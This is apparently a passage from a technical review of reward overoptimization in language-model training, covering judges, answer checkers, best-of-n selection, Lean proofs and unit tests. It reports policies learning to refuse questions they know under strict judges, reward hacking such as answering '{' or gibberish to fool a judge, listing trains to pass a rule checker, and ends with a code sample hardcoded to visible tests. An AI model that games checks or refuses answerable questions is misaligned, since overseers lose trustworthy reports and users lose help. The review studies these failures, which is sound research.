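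A model can stop answering a small category of questions without much effect on its average reward. The regular PopQA test set contained 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing one of these lowers the reward on that question by 0.5, so refusing all 11 lowers the average over 750 questions by only 0.7 on the 100-point scale. In the test with the twelve verdicts, reward fell by more than this, from 74.1 to 71.4, so other questions or chance must account for the rest. A rise in the abstention rate could have been a warning, but the rate fell from 8% to 6%.

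Yue and Vance could find the loss with the answer key only when they checked the right category of questions. PopQA's own label "capital" was too broad. Most of the training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries, so the judges rejected 18% of the confident right answers about capitals, the lowest share among the ten kinds of question compared for Llama.

They recommend checking a judge before training by having it grade answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting rejections by kind of question. They used such a count and five test examples to find a second category, "In what country is X?". On 2,569 new PopQA questions, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions they had previously answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused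 3%. At the key-matched setting, however, the count poorly predicted which kinds of question a policy would refuse.

Benchmarks of abstention may also miss this kind of loss. *AbstentionBench* (2025) focuses on recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should, because precision was generally high in the models it tested. When a model refuses to name a capital it knows, its precision falls but its recall stays the same.

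### Over-refusal without a judge

An answer key can cause needless refusals too. On NQ-open, string matching rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers, and these errors occurred across all kinds of questions. Llama policies trained with this key refused 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. Four of the six Qwen policies said "I don't know" to everything, yet their average reward was 50, barely below the untrained model's 50.7. Unlike the policies that withheld capitals, these four had also lost knowledge. With refusal blocked, they matched the key on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

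Yang and colleagues also found that exact matching was a poor reward for factual questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30% to 32%, while a reference-based judge raised it to 46%. The same judge measured the results, but when people checked a sample of 200 outputs, they found no wrong answer that it had accepted. Matching rules can vary widely in strictness even where answers are more standardized. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), four mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct but rewritten answers.

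Even with a reliable checker, a model can learn to refuse too often if the penalty for errors is too high. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic problems with exact answers. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if accuracy exceeded λ/(1 + λ). With λ at about 9.4, the model needed 90% accuracy, but it started at 70% and never passed 80%. In both runs it ended up refusing at least 99% of test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight samples before training.

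A KL penalty might seem to guard against this, since the untrained model answers nearly everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let P be the probability of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ its starting value, q the chance that the answer is right and β the weight of the penalty. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the push on v is

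P(1 − P) × [2q − 1 − β(v − v₀)]

As P approaches zero, the factor P(1 − P) weakens the penalty's pull back towards answering, along with every other term. Collapse also requires that answering everything gives a lower average reward than abstaining, and that questions share parameters, so that the questions the policy gets wrong also make it less likely to answer the ones it gets right. The Qwen runs on NQ-open fit this account, since answers match the key 26% of the time, for an average reward of 0.26, while abstaining gives 0.5. The proof covers a simplified model, not an ordinary transformer.

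### How far the findings reach

Yue and Vance excluded 31 of the 814 policies from comparisons between graders because they refused at least 95% of test questions. Most of the remaining comparisons use two to six runs each. They wrote the capitals list themselves after noticing that judges rejected such answers, but before running any model on it. Three smaller policies from other families showed the same kind of inherited refusal on TriviaQA, but more weakly.

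The loss also depends on the judge being strict. When Yue and Vance kept the threshold at 0.5 and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, policies trained with judges showed no clear extra loss of former-state capitals. But in that setting, the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen judge abstained half as often as one trained with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

All of these results concern answers of a few words. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests, where a policy could refuse to help. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so Yue and Vance had no pattern to test and trained no policies on that task.

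## Best-of-n selection scored by exact answers and tests

When training changes a policy, a rise in accuracy can have several causes, as the sharpening in Wang's runs showed. In best-of-n selection, the policy stays fixed and only the number of samples changes. A researcher can draw one large pool of answers to each question, check every answer against a key or a test suite, and calculate best-of-n accuracy for any n up to the size of the pool. If accuracy falls as n grows, the proxy's ranking of the answers must be the cause.

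Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write this accuracy as an integral. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of answers at rank u that are right. Then

accuracy(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winner's rank, the same density that gives the KL formula for best-of-n. It concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. Accuracy can therefore fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease close to u = 1 matters only when n is large.

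### One highly scored wrong answer in a hundred

Suppose that, of every 100 answers a policy gives to a question, 40 are right, 59 are wrong and score lower than the right ones, and 1 is wrong but gets the highest score of all. Best-of-n succeeds if the sample includes at least one right answer and does not include the highly scored wrong one, so

accuracy(n) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.59ⁿ

| n | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 256 |
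|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 84% | 91% | 85% | 53% | 37% | 8% |

At first, more samples help because they are more likely to include a right answer. By n = 8, the samples almost certainly include one, and further samples mainly add chances to draw the bad answer. At n = 100, selection does worse than picking an answer at random.

This scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 59 of every 60 pairs, so its AUC is 98%. AUC averages over ordinary pairs, so the error that ruins selection barely lowers it. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 1%, the limit is 4 percentage points at n = 4 and 63 points at n = 100.

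### Selection on mathematics problems with an answer key

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed a peak of this kind a year before Gao and colleagues published their fitted curves. The 2021 paper introduced GSM8K, a set of problems written by contractors. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model of the same size, the verifier, was trained to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. For each new problem, the researchers kept the solution with the highest verifier score.

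Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem (a KL divergence of about 5 nats) and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used the same rule to label the verifier's training data and to measure final accuracy, so differing standards of correctness cannot explain the decline.

They also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions. This worked best with the top 3 to 5 solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. Voting helps because a rare wrong answer with an extreme score gets only one vote.

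Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and for a large enough n, it is

shortfall ≤ C/n + ε√n

C measures how rarely the fixed policy produces good answers. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability a, C is 1/a, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's answers. As n grows, C/n shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while ε√n grows because the search reaches answers that the reward model overrates. The n that minimizes the sum is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so the best n is larger for harder questions and more accurate reward models. The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the shortfall grows with n, but this need not happen with a real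 reward model.

To test real reward models, they drew about 20,000 answers per question and compared best-of-8,192 with a single random answer. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on GSM8K.

| Policy | OASST reward model (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
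| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |

They ran similar comparisons on competition mathematics and on college mathematics and chemistry. Across all the tasks, selecting with OASST at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, left accuracy below its starting point in 9 of 11 comparisons, 5 of them by more than two standard errors. Selecting with the other three reward models left it above the starting point in all 33. This is good evidence that accuracy gains can survive heavy selection. In some experiments, though, accuracy peaked at a smaller n and then fell, while in others it kept rising.

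Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, which accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. This limits how much an extreme score can raise an answer's chances of being selected. With OASST and Mistral-7B, the rule turned the 12% loss on GSM8K into a 4% gain. The comparison favours the new rule because the researchers used its best setting but did not tune n for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well.

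### Why some curves fall and others flatten

Two quantities determine where accuracy ends up on a given question. One is a, the share of the policy's answers that are right. The other is Λ, which is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to receive a given extreme score. Among answers with that score,

odds of being right = a/(1 − a) × Λ

As n grows, accuracy approaches the value this gives for the highest scores, so a policy that is rarely right needs a much more reliable scorer than one that is often right.

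Gui and colleagues show how Λ depends on the distribution of the scorer's errors. Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones, apart from random errors that follow the same distribution for both. If the errors are normal, Λ grows without limit and accuracy approaches 100%. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, Λ levels off. With a = 0.3 and a Laplace scale of 1, Λ levels off at e, about 2.7, and accuracy at 54%. If extreme errors are more common still, as in Student's t distribution, Λ returns to 1 at the highest scores. Accuracy rises, peaks and then falls back to 30%, because an extreme score almost always results from a large error.

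Normally distributed errors can also make accuracy fall if their spread is larger for wrong answers. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 with standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 with standard deviation 2. A right answer is about twice as likely as a wrong one to score near 1, but a wrong answer is about 1,500 times as likely as a right one to score near 6. Picking the highest-scoring answer from enough samples will then do worse than choosing at random. The earlier calculation, in which normal errors only slowed improvement, assumed that the errors did not depend on quality.

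*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a curve that flattens. Qwen2.5-3B answered one multiple-choice mathematics question correctly 30% of the time. Selection with ArmoRM raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed below 80% even for large n. By the formula for the odds, a limit of 80% would correspond to a Λ of about 9. Such intermediate results were common. Best-of-64 had a 10% to 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 questions.

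Rakhsha and colleagues use this uncertainty to improve selection. They draw many small subsets from the pool, take the highest-scoring answer in each, and return the answer picked most often. In the example with one bad answer in a hundred, best-of-8 is right 91% of the time, so a vote over many subsets of eight would almost always be right. The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 comparisons. It can't help when the highest-scoring answer in a subset is usually wrong.

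Gao and colleagues fitted a model's gold scores with the parabola d(α − βd), which falls without limit after its peak. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and with a fixed policy it settles, as n grows, at the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, which may be above or below the starting point. The parabola can therefore fit an accuracy curve over some range of n but not for every n, and it doesn't fit a curve that only flattens.

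### How often newer reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate 256 answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. When the question was included, none of the eight accuracy curves fell by more than chance could explain.

The only clear failure came from the Tulu-3 8B reward model when it scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. The unfamiliar format of the answer-only inputs therefore probably contributed to the failure.

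They then used PPE, a public set of answers already marked for correctness, with 32 answers per question from each of four policies. It covers five tasks: competition mathematics, two multiple-choice sets, instructions with checkable constraints, and Python programs graded by unit tests. Thirteen reward models scored the answers to each task, giving 65 combinations of model and task. In six of these, all on the Python task, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the answers overall.

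Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, produced a clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 points by n = 32. Accuracy fell from the start with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and even the much larger Nemotron-340B. The drops were 8 to 17 points, so choosing a program at random would have been better. The failures may be specific to code, but errors in the unit tests could also have contributed, since this was the only task that used unit tests as the gold reward.

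The number of samples limits what these results can rule out. Thirty-two samples amount to 2.5 nats and 256 to 4.5, both less than the 5 nats at which accuracy peaked for Cobbe and colleagues. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, accuracy was still rising at n = 512 under some error distributions that must eventually make it fall.

A researcher with labelled answers can check directly whether a reward model's top scores are inaccurate. Gui and colleagues used half the questions to find reward models with this problem and to choose a limit on n, then tested the limit on the other half. For the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. The measure based on top scores predicted where a limit would help with an AUC of 0.98. An ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones did almost as well, with an AUC of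 0.97. On these tasks, the reward models with bad top scores were mostly poor at ranking in general, unlike the scorer in the worked example. But a limit clearly helped in only 9 of 130 tests, too few to show which measure predicts better.

### Judges that only accept or reject

Zhou replaced the reward model with an LLM judge that accepts or rejects each answer, and picked at random among the accepted ones. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of the 120 LiveCodeBench problems from the earlier test and judged them itself. Among single programs, the judge accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the hidden unit tests. Among programs selected from 16, it accepted about 88%, and 29% passed. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the actual pass rate grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points without any training.

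On a single problem, such a judge can't produce a peak. As n grows, the result approaches a random accepted program, and its odds of being right are

a/(1 − a) × TPR/FPR

This is the earlier formula with Λ equal to TPR/FPR. Zhou's error rates for single programs were a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.45. With those rates, selection should have raised a 30% pass rate to about 46% if all problems were equally hard. The actual gain was 2 points, which suggests that difficulty varied. If the policy almost never solves some problems and nearly always solves others, selection can improve little, but the judge will still accept at least one program when all 16 are wrong.

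The gap also depended on the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs, the gap at n = 16 was −11 points with strict instructions and +72 with lenient ones. Making a judge sketch its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The 14-billion-parameter judge still had a gap of 22.5 points. In arithmetic, a judge that committed to an answer first accepted almost no wrong answers, because a program could compare the two numbers. Two correct programs can look different, so comparing them again depends on the judge's opinion.

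In a smaller test, Ministral-3-8B wrote and judged 16 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The gap at n = 16 was 35 points, but this figure is less certain because 21% of the solutions were cut off and 32% had no readable final answer. The judge also overrated single solutions without these defects, by 14 points (95% interval 7.5 to 21.7), but the effect of selection on such solutions is unknown.

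### Selecting programs by their tests

A checker can also select the sample. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval or MBPP, two standard benchmarks. The gold reward was HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which add many hidden tests. The original tests were the proxy, so a program that passed them but failed the hidden tests was a false positive.

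With unlimited attempts, this method's accuracy is the share of passing programs that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise that share. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. For several of these models, the share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of sampling would let them match it.

If false positives carry no penalty, extra attempts can't lower the score, and the curve rises and flattens. But bugs that reach users do harm, so the researchers also scored a correct program as 1 and no program as 0, and subtracted a penalty for a false positive. Suppose half the problems are easy, with each attempt correct 80% of the time and falsely passing 1% of the time. The other half are hard, with each attempt correct 1% of the time and falsely passing 2% of the time. If the penalty is 1, the average score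 is 0.39 with one attempt, peaks at 0.47 with three, and then falls towards 0.32. After three attempts, nearly all the easy problems are finished, so further attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

The measured curves had the same shape. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

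The false positives were also less readable than the correct programs, a difference that neither set of tests measures. They scored lower for every model on every measure of readability, such as naming conventions and line length. All these findings required the separate hidden tests, because every selected program would have counted as correct if the original tests had also supplied the gold reward.

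## Exact answers in mathematics and logic: what they miss

Most of the experiments that exposed inflated judge scores used an answer key as the ground truth. The program that applies the key can misread a correct answer and mark it wrong. Even when it reads the answer correctly, it checks only the final answer, which the model may have reached through bad reasoning, memorization or a trick.

### From an answer to a verdict

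An answer checker extracts the final answer, normalizes it by removing differences that shouldn't matter, and compares the result with the key. If the key is "1/2" and a policy correctly finds a probability of 0.5, the checker will mark the answer wrong unless normalization makes the two forms equal.

If the answer key is "1/2" and the solution ends with "the probability is 0.5, or 1 in 2", a program that takes the last number extracts 2 and rejects the answer. A program that searches only inside a prescribed marker extracts nothing if the policy left the marker out. Normalization may remove spaces but leave the full stop in "1/2.", which then doesn't match the key. A program that compares characters rejects "0.5". A numerical comparison accepts it, but needs a tolerance for rounded answers such as 0.333, and a tolerance can let in wrong answers. Symbolic comparison, which uses algebra software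 to test whether two expressions are equal, handles more forms but sometimes crashes.

*Where the Verifier Fails* measures such errors without a judge. It rewrote correct answers without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so every rejection is an error. It scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, covers all 31,266 rewrites.

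| Checker | Accepted, of the kinds it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 42% |

The two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, gave different results for half of the rewrites. Trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. The string rules rejected 25% of the rewrites that converted between fractions and decimals. None of these figures is an error rate for real outputs, because policies don't produce these kinds of rewrites in the proportions that the audit used.

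The cascade failed in a different way. It gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted the rest. But it also accepted every answer that was off by one when the right value was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance was 0.01% of the value. This could go unnoticed in a benchmark with few answers that large. It would be riskier in training, since Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses can stop a policy from improving.

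### How often checkers reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematical training sets. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99 for nearly every combination of checker and set. Recall, or TPR, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the checker, and fell as low as 0.78 on one set. One checker rejected "45°" because the answer key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

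High precision does not guarantee a low FPR, because precision also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose 800 of a policy's 1,000 answers are right. A checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 accepts 720 right answers and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, so its FPR is 3.6%. If a weaker policy gets 200 answers right, the same checker, with the same recall and FPR, accepts 180 right answers and about 29 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 86%.

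*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a worse result from a larger audit. The study had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 problems four times. It kept about 226,000 responses that had the required format but that a common rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models, both shown the reference answer, agreed that 38.5% of these were right. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

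The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right, and the share of right answers that the checker rejected must be much smaller. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, of which the checker accepted at most about 775,000. The 87,000 wrongly rejected answers are therefore at least 10% of all right answers, so recall is at most 0.9, roughly in line with the range Huang and colleagues found.

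Both audits got their labels from language models. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the answers that both of their models accepted and confirmed 199. They did not report a similar check of the answers that one or both models rejected, so the true number of wrongly rejected answers may be higher.

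### When only the format changes

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the measured accuracy equals the true accuracy multiplied by the checker's recall, the fraction of correct answers it accepts. Recall can change during training even if the policy gets no better or worse at mathematics.

Suppose a policy trained on an LLM judge's reward gets 60% of problems right throughout training. At first the checker can parse 95% of the right answers, so it reports 57% accuracy. The policy then starts writing "one half" instead of "1/2", or stops using the answer marker, so the checker can parse only 70% of the right answers and reports 42%. If the judge's acceptance rate rises over the same period, the graph looks exactly like overoptimization. Part of the judge's gain may well be false, but the reported 15-point fall in accuracy comes entirely from parsing failures. Two of Wang's runs showed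 a false collapse of this kind.

The error can also make a policy seem to improve more than it has. If the checker supplies the reward, a policy's measured accuracy can rise from 42% to 60% just because the policy learns the format that the checker reads. *Checking the Checkers* cites policies that learned to add the answer marker for this reason, and one that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. A simple test for both distortions is to rescore the same outputs with a more lenient extraction rule and have people read the answers whose verdicts change.

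False rejections also slow training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is rejected. Early in training, the checker in Xu and colleagues' experiments rejected every answer in about 50% of groups, while the language models did so in only 35%. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to reconsider the answers the checker rejected, and used the two together to assign rewards.

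How much TinyV helped depends on which grader scored the results. The table compares policies trained with TinyV and with the checker alone. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Policy | Gain on hard-to-match answers, graded by a language model | Average gain on three benchmarks, graded by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 points | 0.2 points |
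| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |

A rule-based grader would miss any improvement in answers whose form it can't parse, so the larger gains may be real. But TinyV was trained on language models' verdicts, and a language model then graded the policy that TinyV had rewarded. If TinyV and that grader are lenient in the same way, the same pattern would appear. As *Checking the Checkers* points out, Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

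### A judge as the oracle

Huang and colleagues used a similar combination to train Qwen2.5-7B policies with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a reference-based judge then reconsidered the answers the checker rejected. With the checker alone, the best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised it to 57.3%.

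The researchers then fine-tuned that judge on labelled verdicts. On answers that the checker had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it did worse in training. Around step 450 the reward rose sharply, and the policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Accuracy peaked at 55.6% and later collapsed. On a second mathematical training set, the policy trained with this judge scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the policy trained with the checker alone.

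To find out when the reward stopped being accurate, Huang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them against the answer key. They call GPT-4o's score the oracle reward. The training reward diverged from it at about step 450. But GPT-4o is itself an LLM judge, and its agreement with people had been measured on ordinary answers, whereas the policy's late outputs were very unusual. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers 14.6% of the time on average. Su's policy also misled GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had the correct answers. GPT-4o had also labelled the data used to fine-tune the smaller judge, which is another reason the two models might make the same mistakes.

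The collapse clearly happened, because "{" is plainly not a solution and benchmark accuracy also fell. When it began is less certain. The training reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at step 450, but that comparison would have missed any earlier hack that worked on both graders. Scoring the same samples with the rule-based checker alone would have given a second estimate of the starting point that did not depend on a judge.

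Testing the judges with empty answers beforehand would not have predicted which run failed. The untrained judge accepted 23.6% of such answers and the fine-tuned judge 29.5%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained one. Later work by Lyu and colleagues suggests also measuring how often the policy produces each pattern.

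xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, resisted reward hacking better. With it in the combination, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on a set of competition problems was still rising at the end of training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more text to manipulate.

### Right answers from bad reasoning or from memory

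Even a perfect reading of the final answer gives little information about the steps before it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key and look for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. One solution gave the value of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, and still reached the right final answer. Another assumed three values of an unknown function without giving a reason.

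The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with best-of-n and several other methods that use more computation per problem. Accuracy generally rose with more samples, whether judged by the answer key or by human reading, but the gap between the two measures remained. On harder problems, a larger share of the correct answers came from flawed solutions. On competition problems, that share was also higher for general-purpose models than for models specialized in mathematics.

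The gap was even larger for pass@n, which counts a problem as solved if any of n samples has the right answer, because more samples give more chances to get the answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Real models guess on fewer of their samples, but their guesses are more likely to be right than random ones. Pass@n is often treated as the upper limit on what selecting among samples could achieve. On this evidence, that limit is too high if the reasoning matters.

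When two mistakes cancel and the final answer is right, the flawed reasoning matters to a student reading the solution but not to someone who needs only the answer. How many solutions count as flawed depends on how strict the annotators are. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if it jumped to the answer without essential steps, although some of those jumps may reflect sound reasoning that the model didn't write down. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o all did poorly at picking out the flawed solutions, so they could not replace the annotators. These judges are now old models, and none of the models that wrote the solutions produced long chains of reasoning.

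A policy can also recall a right answer from memory. Hiding the answer key does not rule this out, because a public benchmark's problems may be in the policy's training data. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In another experiment in the review, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so accuracy measured against an answer key can rise a lot even when the reward teaches the model no mathematics. Some researchers attribute the gain to memorized problems, and others to a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already had. Either way, a gain on an old benchmark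 needs to be compared with the gain from random rewards, or with results on problems newer than the model.

### Lists in place of rules

In mathematics the answer is usually a value, but in some logic tasks it is a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

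The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual checker applies the submitted rule to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Some models wrote the list in the form of a general rule. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

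To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but kept their colours and other properties the same. A real rule still gives the right labels, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score the usual checker would have given.

| Model | Rule still works after renaming | Works only with the original names | Score from the usual checker (calculated) |
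|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The usual checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which found almost none of the rules, well above GPT-5, which found half of them.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because the models they believe were trained without it never took one. This comparison is weak evidence, since they only presume how the OpenAI models were trained, and two smaller or earlier OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts.

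Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in two runs of about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the usual checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points out of 10 apart. When the reward required the rule to still work after renaming, the gap stayed near zero. Programs compute both scores, so a judge's bias can't explain the difference, but they ran each version only once.

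Renaming catches only rules that list trains by name. A model could instead list the full set of properties of each eastbound train, and that rule would still pass after renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this, just as held-out tests catch a program written to fit the visible ones.

### Checking the explanation as well as the answer

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task outside mathematics in which a program can grade a model's reasons as well as its answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision. The model states the decision and cites its reasons, and the exact score measures how well the cited features match the ones that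 settled it.

The researchers compared this score with simpler checks, using pairs of explanations of different quality. Selection error is the probability that a check ranks the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half an error. A check based only on the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, because such a check gives the same score to two explanations that reach the same decision.

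A 4-billion-parameter model had an exact score of 0.731 before training. Training with the exact score as the reward raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Rewarding only the decision left the score almost unchanged, at 0.714. The model already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of 150 steps all its outputs earned the same reward and it learned nothing from those steps. In mathematics, too, once a policy reliably reaches the right answers, an answer key provides no training signal for improving its working.

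Rewarding explanations can also backfire. One check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing nearly every feature passes this check, and the model learned to cite about eight of the ten. Its reward reached 0.940 while its exact score fell to 0.667. An LLM judge did no harm when it only identified which features an explanation cited and a program did the scoring. This suggests one way to combine the two kinds of grader, but it requires a program that can check for the right reasons, and no such program is available for ordinary mathematical solutions.

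In a formal proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so a proof with an invalid step does not pass. But the kernel certifies only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. A translation can also make a true claim false. For example, (n − 1) + 1 = n holds for every whole number in ordinary arithmetic, but it fails at n = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because subtraction stops at zero and 0 − 1 is 0.

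Such mistakes are common enough to affect scores. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults. Software proved that 398 of these were real. Some faults made problems too easy, and others made them impossible. The review also describes a system that automatically translated models' answers into Lean before trying to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

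## Unit tests: what they miss, and what judges catch

An answer key gives the one answer to a question, but unit tests check only a sample of the inputs a function has to handle. A program can therefore pass every test without doing what the developer wanted. This can happen for several reasons, which need different remedies.

### Four ways to pass

Take the earlier task of writing a function that returns the largest number in a list. It has two visible tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 3, and the list containing only 5 should give 5. An honest programmer might write this:

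```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function passes both tests but returns 0 for the list −4, −2, because its starting value of 0 is larger than both numbers. Held-out tests catch this bug only if one of them uses a list containing only negative numbers.

A policy can also write its outputs to fit the visible tests:

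```python
def largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 3
    return 5
```

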